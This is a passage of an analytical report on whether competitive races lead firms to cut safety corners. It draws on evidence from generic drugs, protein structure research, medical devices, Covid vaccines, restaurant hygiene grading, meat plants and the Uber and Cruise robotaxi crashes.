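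The Indian-made drugs had 54% more serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability and death. ScienceAlert cautions that nobody knows whether the drugs caused these events. Doctors and patients report events they suspect a drug caused, but someone ill enough to take a medicine may end up in hospital for other reasons. The number of reports also depends on how many people take each version, so the comparison's accuracy depends on how well it adjusts for sales. However, these sources of error would produce the gap only if they differed between Indian and American copies of the same drug, and patients rarely know which copy they have.

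Older drugs provide the most important evidence on the effect of competition. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, a summary from Seoul National University, where Park works, describes the difference as particularly pronounced for mature generics. These are typically the cheapest, because more makers have entered the market and each has had longer to cut costs. If Indian factories were worse for reasons unrelated to price, such as a shortage of skilled staff, their new products should have shown a similarly large gap.

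Enforcement could also explain part of the pattern. The FDA has long warned most foreign factories before an inspection, which gives them time to prepare, while its US inspections are usually a surprise. Price pressure and weak inspection probably reinforce each other, since a company gains from cutting corners only if it expects to get away with it. South First's *Indian generic drugs linked to 54 percent higher rate of severe adverse events* quotes the researchers' view that the FDA has the detailed data to find the cause. The 54 percent figure is an average, and many Indian factories make good drugs.

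### A reward for filing first

The Hatch-Waxman Act also created a race to challenge drug patents. Several patents usually protect a successful drug, and a company that wants to sell a copy before they expire must declare that they are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. The first company to file such a challenge can earn 180 days in which the FDA approves no other challenger's copy. The original maker can keep selling its own version, but the price falls much less with one copy on the market than with ten. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court noted that the 180 days could be worth several hundred million dollars.

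A company that filed one day late used to get none of this reward. Employees of generic makers camped outside an FDA office, some for weeks, to file on the first morning the law allowed. In 2003 the FDA ended the queues by letting every company that filed on the first day share the reward. Companies no longer had to file hours ahead of their rivals, but they still had to develop the drug, test it and write up the results in time for that day.

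An application must be substantially complete to count as first. FDA staff can quickly check that every required test result is present, but they may need years to discover that a result is false. A company therefore qualifies for the 180 days of exclusivity by its filing date, before the FDA has reviewed the quality of its work. Congress reduced this weakness in 2003 with a rule that a first filer usually loses its exclusivity if it fails to win at least tentative approval within 30 months.

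Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, competed keenly for these rewards. It filed the first challenge to the patents on Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, which was for years the world's best-selling medicine. The Indian news site Counterview (2025) describes how the whistleblower Dinesh Thakur exposed poor practices at the company.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal penalties and civil settlements. It admitted selling batches of drugs made under inadequate conditions and not telling the FDA promptly when some batches failed tests. It also admitted making false statements about stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months later than it reported. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should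 have been months apart.

These false statements were in annual reports on drugs already on sale, so the plea did not prove that Ranbaxy had invented data to win a race. Other evidence makes that motive plausible. The FDA concluded in 2009 that one of the company's factories had also falsified data in applications, including some still under review. In a court settlement three years later, Ranbaxy gave up any claim to the 180 days on three pending applications. But the company may also have falsified tests to save money, which it could have done even with no hope of filing first. Most companies that did file first have never faced such charges.

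Ranbaxy kept its reward for its generic version of Lipitor. The FDA approved the drug in November 2011 for production at a New Jersey factory, and a year later the company recalled 41 batches because they might contain tiny glass particles.

### Scientists who race and scientists who do not

Structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes, offers a better comparison than a court case, which cannot show how the same company would have behaved without a race. Drug designers use these shapes to find molecules that will attach to a protein. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which scientists deposit each structure they solve. The archive records when work on a structure reached certain stages and includes objective measures of its quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect.

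The longer scientists work on a protein's structure, the better it becomes, but the greater the chance that another team publishes first. The most important proteins should attract the most teams, so work on them should be the most rushed. Hill and Stein measured a protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using features known before the work began, including the protein's organism, its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th.

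Two teams were working on the same protein at about the same time in roughly 10% of important projects and 6% of unimportant ones. Scientists took about two and a half months (11%) less to go from collecting the data to depositing the structure in important projects than in unimportant ones. The important structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter.

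Hill and Stein found that important projects were still about half a standard deviation lower in quality than unimportant ones by the same lead scientist, so the gap is probably not just due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this comparison. Adjusting for protein size, the best available indicator of difficulty, reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%, so the gap also doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve.

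Structural-genomics groups provide a stronger test because they have little reason to race. These publicly funded teams fill gaps in the archive for others to use. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so being first matters much less to them. The table, based on Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how each group's work differed between an unimportant protein and an important one.

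| | Change in time taken | Change in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who race to publish | 2.5 months less | −0.65 |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months more | −0.26 |
| Difference between the groups | 4.3 months | −0.39 |

The structural-genomics groups, which did not race, worked more slowly on important proteins, while other scientists worked faster. Quality was lower for important proteins in both groups, which suggests that these proteins are somewhat harder or that even the structural-genomics groups care a little about being first. If difficulty explains all of the decline in the structural-genomics groups, competition accounts for about 60% of the decline among other scientists.

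The two groups differ in more than their motives. Structural-genomics groups work on smaller, simpler proteins and use larger teams. If they put every protein through the same process, the quality of their work would vary less with a protein's importance, regardless of how they viewed competition. But that would not explain why they spent longer on the important proteins.

One of Hill and Stein's simpler comparisons is less clear. Structures that turned out to have been in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not detectably lower. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, usually without knowing whether any exist, so a team with no rival may still rush. To better capture the effect of feared competition, they compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition but are no more complex.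 The human protein structures took about two months less and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists in several fields expected on a project. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out differences in the projects' difficulty or the scientists' character as explanations, but participants only stated their plans and didn't have to carry them out.

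A modest reward for finishing first was apparently enough to cause this rush. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal, but they still earned most of the credit.

Another team can recover most of the lost quality by solving the protein again, but this usually requires a whole new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others rushed. Until someone improves it, a poor structure can delay drug design, and about 35% of the structures from scientists who race are less detailed than a common standard for that use. Scientists can replace a poor structure later, but a better version of a badly made drug comes too late for a patient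 who has already taken it.

### Who pays for the regulator's learning

The first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA faces an extra burden, because the agency must work out how to judge it. Using data from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them. These figures imply that a pioneer waited about 28 months and a follower about 21. According to a conference summary of the research, such a delay costs about 8% of the product's expected lifetime revenue.

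The technical novelty of the device explained little of the delay. Whether the regulator has written down its requirements seems to matter more. Stern studied nine devices for which the FDA published formal guidance and found that approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Later companies therefore free ride on the pioneer's dealings with the regulator.

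Earlier studies found the opposite for drugs, where regulators approved the first product of its kind faster than later ones. Stern (2013) explained in an online discussion that approval times lengthen a drug pioneer's time alone on the market and shorten a device pioneer's. The same regulator can therefore strengthen the reward for being first in one industry and weaken it in another. A device company that expects to lose seven months to its follower has less reason to cut a month of testing to arrive first, though it may also decide not to develop the device at all.

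A longer approval process does not always make products safer. Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers, who found evidence that relaxing the approval rules for medical devices can make the devices safer and can help small firms and those with little regulatory experience. If Rogers is right, part of what a pioneer spends on approval is not an investment in safety.

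### When a rival's product fails

When a medical device fails after reaching the market, competitors can take the failure as a warning and check their own products, or as an opportunity to win customers from the failed device's maker. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, studied which response occurs. The draft paper covers US medical devices from 2003 to 2015 and measures the time between a firm's successive applications to sell a new product. It counts only recalls for defects that could do some harm.

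In 2005, for example, the pacemaker manufacturer Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, after some had malfunctioned and patients had died. It did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in quick succession.

The wider data show a similar pattern for modest improvements to existing devices, which make up nearly all of the applications. Firms submitted one about every 160 days on average. A large increase in a firm's own recalls (one standard deviation) was associated with a delay of 75 days. A one-standard-deviation increase in its competitors' recalls was associated with a new product 42 days sooner. The reaction to competitors' recalls was strongest where few firms competed, and it came almost entirely from firms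 active in many kinds of device.

The estimates are smaller in a later version of the study. In the draft, a single recall delayed the firm's next modest improvement to the same type of product by 197 days. *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a summary of a talk by Stern, reports that one recall delays new products by at most 43 days, and that a large increase in rivals' recalls speeds them up by a little over two weeks. Only broad firms and publicly traded firms reacted to rivals. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers measure it.

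For most device makers that reacted, a rival's failure seems to have been an opportunity. This is some evidence against the idea that followers wait and learn from the leader's accidents. Medical devices are very profitable, and a recall usually shows that one company made a product badly, not that the product cannot work. Ball, Macher and Stern cite research by Krieger on new product development, which raises the possibility that a competitor's failure can instead signal danger and make a firm retreat. Followers may be more cautious when the leader's accident reveals something about the technology they share.

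Firms that moved faster after a rival's recall did not necessarily cut corners. Stern found no link between the timing of these new products and their later quality. The firms that had the recalls took longer to release their next products, but those products were no safer. Stern concludes that the recall mainly distracted them. Engineers who would have been designing the next device were repairing the last one. A slow release is therefore poor evidence of care unless it is clear how the company used the time.

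### Nine vaccine makers agree not to hurry

In the summer of 2020, the race for a Covid-19 vaccine had many of the features that might lead companies to cut corners. People around the world were waiting for a vaccine, several companies were at similar stages in developing one, and President Trump had suggested that one could be ready before the election on 3 November. In August, Russia approved a vaccine that had not yet been through a large trial.

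On 8 September the heads of nine companies publicly pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorisation of a vaccine only after a large final-stage trial, designed to satisfy regulators such as the FDA, had shown it to be safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The same day, news broke that AstraZeneca had paused its trials because a participant had fallen ill.

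The leaders faced a test a month later, when the FDA announced that it expected companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. Pfizer, which was developing its vaccine with BioNTech, had hoped to know by the end of October whether it worked. The company now said that it would not apply before the third week of November, when the safety data would be ready. It applied on 20 November. The FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

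The pledge may not have caused this restraint, because the FDA's standard would have stopped an early application anyway. But the companies made the pledge when many people doubted that the FDA could hold to its standard under political pressure. A regulator can hardly authorise a vaccine before its maker applies, so the companies protected that standard by promising not to apply early.

The COVID-19 vaccine makers also had a strong common interest in safety. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. An unsafe vaccine from one company could have frightened people away from all of them, so each company had a reason to want the others to be careful. Fear of lawsuits was probably less important, since US law protected the makers from most injury claims.

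A company that came second could also still sell its vaccine, because no single company could have supplied the world and governments had ordered from several before anyone knew whose vaccine would work. The US had agreed in July to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA allowed their use, and signed a similar contract with Moderna in August. In models of technology races, too, developers can be more cautious when the penalty for losing is milder. Generic makers before 2003, by contrast, could lose the whole reward through a delay of one day.

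Each company could easily see whether the others kept their promise. The trials were public, independent boards monitored the safety data, and an application to the FDA would have been front-page news within hours. The promise was also specific, which left the companies free to save time elsewhere. They built factories and produced doses during the trials, and would have discarded the doses if a vaccine had failed. Governments carried much of that financial risk, so a company could move quickly without having to cut back on testing.

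Makers in Russia and China did not sign, and China had begun giving vaccines to selected groups that summer while large trials were still under way. But those makers could not sell in the US without the FDA's permission, so the nine companies did not risk losing American customers to a less careful competitor.

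## Food: brands, large buyers and small producers

The FDA examined the trial data for each Covid-19 vaccine before authorising it, but nobody tests every hamburger. Customers cannot check the meat themselves, because meat that carries dangerous bacteria can look, smell and taste normal. Even people who fall ill seldom learn what caused it. Ollinger, Moore and Chandran (2004) explain in *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* that they would have to recognise that food was to blame, identify which food, remember where they bought it and find out who produced it. By then they have eaten the food that could have been tested, and the shop may have several suppliers.

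Lawsuits do little to fill this gap, since victims can rarely prove that a particular food made them ill. In *Weighing Incentives for Food Safety in Meat and Poultry*, Ollinger and Ballenger (2003) see more promise in brands, which help customers identify whom to avoid after an outbreak, and in large buyers that can test a supplier's meat and visit its factory. Inspections can also help customers choose, but only if someone publishes the results.

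### Restaurants before and after grade cards

For years, inspectors in Los Angeles County scored restaurant kitchens out of 100, but the public took little notice. They deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They could not fine anyone, and they closed a restaurant only in extreme cases, such as an infestation or two consecutive scores below 60. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, inspectors began giving each restaurant a card for its window with an A for a score in the 90s, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s.

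In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie used 127,111 of these inspections to study how much restaurants cared about cleanliness when customers couldn't see it. They expected chains to care more, because a customer who has a bad experience at one outlet may avoid all the others. The table gives average scores.

| Restaurants | Before grade cards | After grade cards |
|---|---|---|
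| All restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Chains, company-owned | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chains, franchised | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Burger King, company-owned | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Burger King, franchised | 82.1 | 94.1 |

The averages overstate the improvement, because until July 1997 inspectors could also deduct up to 25 points for their overall impression. The differences between types of restaurant are more informative. Before the cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent ones of similar size and cuisine in the same city.

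Chains might simply find it cheaper to keep a kitchen clean, since they can use the same equipment and procedures everywhere. Jin and Leslie reasoned that a cost advantage would remain after grade cards were introduced, while an advantage based on reputation would shrink once every restaurant displayed a hygiene grade. Chains improved by 3.9 points less than independents, so their advantage shrank. Jin and Leslie roughly estimate that concern for reputation had already raised chains' scores by 70% as much as the cards raised those of independents.

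But the scores of all restaurants moved closer together after grading. The chains' lead over the average restaurant and the general spread of scores both fell by about half, so relative to that spread the chains were as far ahead as before. A second comparison weakens this objection. Among restaurants in the same city that scored equally well after grading, chains had scored 2.7 points higher than independents beforehand.

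Over a third of the chain restaurants belonged to franchisees, local owners who pay to use the chain's name. Franchisees can free ride on that name, because one who skimps on cleaning keeps all the savings while the damage to the name falls on every outlet. Before grading, franchised Burger Kings scored 4.9 points lower than company-owned ones. The gap disappeared after grading began, although the general narrowing of scores would have closed only about half of it.

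Burger King is the clearest case, but franchised McDonald's restaurants scored slightly higher than company-owned ones, and there was no difference at Taco Bell. Across all chains the gap was about one point, and it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. When twenty restaurants passed from a chain to a franchisee before grading began, their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, the opposite of what free riding predicts. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners tend to improve restaurants they have just bought.

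Some independent restaurants also seem to have had a reputation to protect. The ranking of Los Angeles cities by restaurant hygiene hardly changed for two years, then changed dramatically when the cards arrived. Jin and Leslie infer that customers in some cities had known more than customers elsewhere about which kitchens were clean, perhaps because they were local regulars. More direct measures of repeat business, such as the number of hotel workers nearby, gave contradictory results.

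### Did the cards make food safer?

In their earlier study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined the inspections with tax records of restaurants' sales. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. They estimate that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%.

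That study's most famous result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that the result did not hold. Southern California had suffered a huge Salmonella outbreak a few years before grading began, and admissions were already falling as it faded. The original method produces the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

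In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California. They acknowledge that the fall is clear in comparison with central and northern California but not with the rest of southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had also used the hospital figures to check that inspectors had not become more lenient once their scores determined the letter in the window. Without that check, it is less certain how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The revenue figures still show that customers responded to the cards, which gave restaurants a reason to want an A.

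### Large plants and demanding buyers

Raw meat often carries only a shop's label, so a slaughter plant may be even less visible to diners than an independent restaurant. Ollinger, Moore and Chandran surveyed 1,725 meat and poultry plants, and nearly 1,000 replied. They asked, for example, whether a plant pasteurised carcasses with steam and how often it cleaned its drains, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for cattle slaughter plants, as summarised by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. A "demanding buyer" is a major customer that tests the meat or sets stricter rules than the government.

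| | Smallest fifth of plants | Largest fifth of plants | No demanding buyer | Demanding buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Equipment | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Testing | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Careful removal of hides | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Sanitation | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Operations | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The two comparisons give almost identical results, probably because large plants are more likely to supply large buyers. The table therefore can't show whether size or the buyer matters more.

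Cost explains much of the difference in equipment. A machine that heats carcasses enough to kill bacteria could cost more than $1 million. Spread over five years, that is about $0.52 per animal for a plant that slaughters 100 cattle an hour and $26 for one that slaughters two. Cleaning a knife after each carcass costs about the same per animal in any plant, and small plants scored much closer to large ones on sanitation. A small plant's low overall score is therefore weak evidence that its owner cares less about safety.

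Large plants also have more to fear from a mistake. In the agency's example, a worker ruptures an animal's intestines just after the hourly cleaning. At a fast plant, this contaminates 100 carcasses before the next cleaning, and mixing the trimmings spreads the bacteria to 2,000 bins of meat. At a slow plant, it contaminates two carcasses and 40 bins. The risk per pound is the same because the fast plant produces 50 times as much meat, but health officials are much more likely to notice and trace an outbreak from 2,000 bins. For the same reason, a count of recalls would make large firms look more dangerous than they are.

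Evidence from school lunches better separates a buyer's effect on safety from the kind of plant the buyer attracts. The government buys ground beef for schools and rejects any that contains Salmonella. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) reports that 0.7% of samples of this beef tested positive, compared with 1.6% of samples of beef that the same suppliers sold to other customers. Plant size and management cannot explain that difference. But a supplier might achieve it partly by sending its cleanest batches to schools, which would not make the beef it sells to other customers any safer.

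The contract apparently also attracted plants that were already better at keeping meat clean. Plants that had government approval but chose not to supply schools had Salmonella in 4.1% of their samples, far more than the active suppliers had in the beef they sold elsewhere.

Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, estimate how much regulation and market incentives each reduced Salmonella in meat and poultry in 2000. About a third of the reduction came from cleaning and monitoring that the law required, and two-thirds from steps that managers chose. Contracts with customers or suppliers motivated nearly half of the managers' share. Regulation also influenced the rest, because the government limited how many samples could test positive and let managers decide how to meet the limit.

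### How Burger King punished a supplier

In August 1997 Hudson Foods recalled about 25 million pounds of ground beef because of *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure. Burger King ended its contract with Hudson. Ollinger and Ballenger write that this forced Hudson out of the industry, while Ollinger, Moore and Chandran write that Hudson left the hamburger-patty business. The narrower description fits better, since Hudson was mainly a poultry company.

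The government rarely imposed a penalty as severe as the loss of a major customer. Its inspectors could temporarily shut down a dirty machine or department, but from 1999 to 2001 they did so only about once for every 75 plants. They could also close a plant by withdrawing from it, but they seldom did, because long court cases followed.

Burger King was protecting its own name after four children died in 1992 and 1993 following an outbreak at a competing chain, Jack in the Box, according to *Managing for Safer Food* (Ollinger and Mueller, 2003). Diners could blame a restaurant even if they had never heard of the company that made the patty. A restaurant chain can therefore give a supplier unknown to diners a reason to care about safety, though only if the supplier wants its business. In 2001, about 45% of meat processing plants and 66% of poultry processing plants had contracts with stricter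 requirements than the government's.

### When the regulator named weak plants

Smaller buyers cannot afford to test every supplier, but they can use results that a regulator posts online. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, which regulates US meat, began rating chicken slaughter plants in 2006. From 2008 to 2010 it published the names of those with mediocre or poor results on its Salmonella tests. The share of chicken samples that tested positive fell from about 14% to 2% between 2005 and 2014.

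Publication cannot explain the whole decline. The sharpest falls came between 2006 and 2007, before the agency named any plants, and in 2011, when it cut the permitted share of positive samples from 21.5% to 9.8%. Plants may have cleaned up early because they expected the agency to name them, or large buyers may have become stricter on their own. Ollinger and Rhodes found that about three-quarters of the decline coincided with the disclosure policy and the new limit, but this figure does not separate their effects.

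Publication may also have made the stricter limit possible. The agency had to consider the cost to manufacturers, and it could not easily argue that plants could afford to do better until falling Salmonella levels provided the evidence.

### Famous names with deadly failures

A well-known company with a reputation to protect can still cause a deadly outbreak. In the late 1990s, frankfurters from a Sara Lee plant carried *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to pregnant women and the elderly. At least 15 people died and six women miscarried. According to Ollinger and colleagues, the outbreak cost the company $76 million directly and more than $200 million in lost sales. The threat of such losses had not prevented the outbreak. Managers may underestimate a rare danger, or take reasonable precautions and still fail.

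A market leader can also conceal harm. Sanlu was China's best-selling maker of infant milk powder when news broke in September 2008 that its product contained melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. Sanlu had known for weeks. Inspectors then found melamine in powder from 21 other companies, including the large dairy companies Mengniu and Yili. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died.

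In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang studied how contamination affected Chinese dairy exporters. Export revenue at firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the industry's trend. The effect on firms with no contaminated products was still 64% as large. Exporters that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected ones.

Foreign buyers apparently judged these exporters by their country, a case of what economists call collective reputation. Each firm has less reason to be careful when it shares the benefit of its precautions with every competitor and suffers for their mistakes. The same can happen with unbranded meat, where an outbreak may lead customers to avoid all hamburger. In medical devices, by contrast, competitors brought out new products faster after a rival's recall, probably in part because doctors knew whose device had failed.

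### What rules cost a small plant

In 1996 the US government required every meat and poultry plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records. This cost small plants far more per pound than large ones. In the smallest fifth of cattle slaughter plants, one-off costs averaged 5.5 cents per pound of annual output, compared with 0.9 cents in the largest fifth. Yearly costs were 2.3 cents per pound in the smallest fifth and 0.8 cents in the largest.

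The manager of a plant with 18 employees told the survey that the plant made so many products it needed 19 separate plans. Half the staff met for an hour or two nearly every week for 14 months, and the labour alone cost more than $100,000. A very large plant that produces only boxed beef needs far fewer plans and can spread the cost over millions of pounds of meat.

Yet safety rules do not always cost small plants proportionally more. Ollinger and Mueller found that complying with the older rules, which mostly required cleaning and keeping raw meat away from cooked meat, took about the same share of costs in large and small plants. Cleaning costs rise with output, whereas a written plan costs about the same whether a plant slaughters two cattle a day or two thousand.

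Ollinger and colleagues expected medium-sized plants to suffer most from the 1996 rule. The smallest plants often sell special cuts to local customers and can raise their prices, but medium-sized plants that sell ordinary beef compete directly with the largest producers.

### Why small producers get exemptions

Lawmakers often relieve small producers of such costs to keep them in business and preserve local food. The 1996 rule gave plants with fewer than ten employees two years longer to comply than those with more than 500. US law also lets a farmer who slaughters no more than 1,000 home-raised chickens a year sell them without routine federal inspection. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 exempts farms from most of its rules on growing produce if they sell less than about $500,000 of food a year, mostly to consumers or to nearby shops and restaurants. These farms must show their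 name and address to buyers, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption after an outbreak.

The case for such exemptions is strongest where customers know the producer and can punish a careless one. Slaughter plants often sell to people who will never learn the plant's name. Ollinger and Ballenger report how many plants closed between 1992 and 1996, broken down by how well the plants had kept up the required cleaning and controls.

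| Type of plant | Best tenth on controls: share that closed | Worst tenth on controls: share that closed |
|---|---|---|
| Small slaughter plants | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Large slaughter plants | 0% | 7.1% |
| Small processing plants | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Large processing plants | 0% | 7.3% |

Neglecting hygiene seems to have helped small slaughter plants survive, but among all other kinds of plants, those with poor hygiene records were more likely to close. The zeros probably come from very few plants, since most good performers were small.

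Regulation also matters most to plants like these. Ollinger and Moore found that required tasks accounted for more than half of Salmonella control in about a quarter of plants, and for all of it in some. Exempting such a plant could remove most of its reason to be careful. This is an inference from plants that had to follow the rules, and comparing similar plants just above and below a size limit would test it directly.

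Exemptions might still do little harm overall, because the largest fifth of cattle plants produce about 90% of the meat. That argument, which is also relevant to size thresholds in AI laws, holds only if a small producer's worst accident is small too. A farmer who sells chickens at a market can poison only a limited number of people, but a small supplier whose ingredient goes into many companies' products can cause a national outbreak.

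### Separating reputation, size and rank

Small processing plants help test whether size alone explains carelessness. They were as small as the slaughter plants that benefited from neglect, but the processing plants with the worst records were more likely to close than those with the best. Ollinger and Ballenger attribute the difference to brands, because companies that make sausages and similar products usually put a name on them. A small firm can therefore have a reputation at stake if its customers can identify it.

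The Burger King comparison shows that a famous name is also not enough to ensure a clean kitchen. Franchised and company-owned outlets had the same name, similar equipment and the same menu, but their owners bore different shares of the damage from a dirty kitchen. Posting each outlet's grade made every owner accountable for the hygiene of their own outlets.

None of these studies was designed to measure market rank, but Jin and Leslie's figures allow a rough comparison of three hamburger chains. McDonald's was the clear market leader. Before grading, its company-owned restaurants in Los Angeles averaged 81.1, compared with 83.6 at Jack in the Box and 87.0 at Burger King. The franchised outlets of all three chains scored about 82, with McDonald's slightly behind. After grading, McDonald's was still last in both groups. These are only three chains in one county, and they may have differed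 in ways unrelated to rank. Jack in the Box, for example, had experienced a deadly outbreak only a few years earlier.

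## Self-driving cars: the leader and the companies trying to catch it

Robotaxis are a closer comparison for general AI than trucks or hamburgers. Safe driving is most of what a robotaxi company sells, so it can hardly lead its market without driving safely, whereas McDonald's could lead the hamburger market without having the cleanest kitchens. Robotaxi software learns to drive largely from examples, so its engineers cannot list in advance everything it will do. Anyone can see which company is ahead by counting its cities, rides and miles, and the first to operate on a large scale gains data, permits and regular customers.

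It also takes a long time to learn how risky a company's cars are. On the streets where Waymo, the leader, operates, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures someone about once every 5 million miles. A company whose cars have driven 2 million miles without such a crash may be safer than human drivers, or it may have been lucky. The comparison with general AI has limits, since a faulty robotaxi harms a few people at a time and the company can take its whole fleet off the road within hours.

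Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Uber, General Motors (through its subsidiary Cruise) and Tesla have all tried to catch it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

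According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely saw people do so.

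The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, so that false alarms wouldn't make the cars brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software would only sound a warning and slow the car gently. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, to avoid possible interference between the two sets of radar. Simulations by Volvo and a re-enactment by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, suggest that an unmodified car might have missed her or hit her at a lower speed. Uber later fixed the interference by changing the frequency of its radars. It also removed the one-second wait without increasing false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

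These choices left the operator as the main protection. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had reason to know this, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

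About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cruise, which was also behind Waymo, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan.

Uber told investigators that having one operator per car let it run more test cars. This is the clearest documented case of Uber giving up safety for speed. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator's distraction and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors, but did not mention competition.

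Other evidence suggests that Uber felt strong competitive pressure. In 2016 Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, called self-driving technology "basically existential" for the company, since a rival with driverless taxis could undercut every Uber driver. Days after the crash, the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Waymo had reported an average of almost 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

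Several models of technology races predict that a follower this far behind will reduce its effort. They also tend to assume that harm comes from finished products, but Uber's car killed someone during testing, when the company had no driverless service to sell.

### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software had labelled the event a side collision, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

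California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials video of only the collision and the initial stop. Cruise maintained it had shown them the whole recording.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). In the summary Cruise published, the firm concludes that Cruise played or tried to play the full video for officials on 3 October, but never told them about the dragging. In three meetings, internet problems kept officials from seeing the full video, according to the programmer Dan Luu's detailed reading of the findings. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied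 with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

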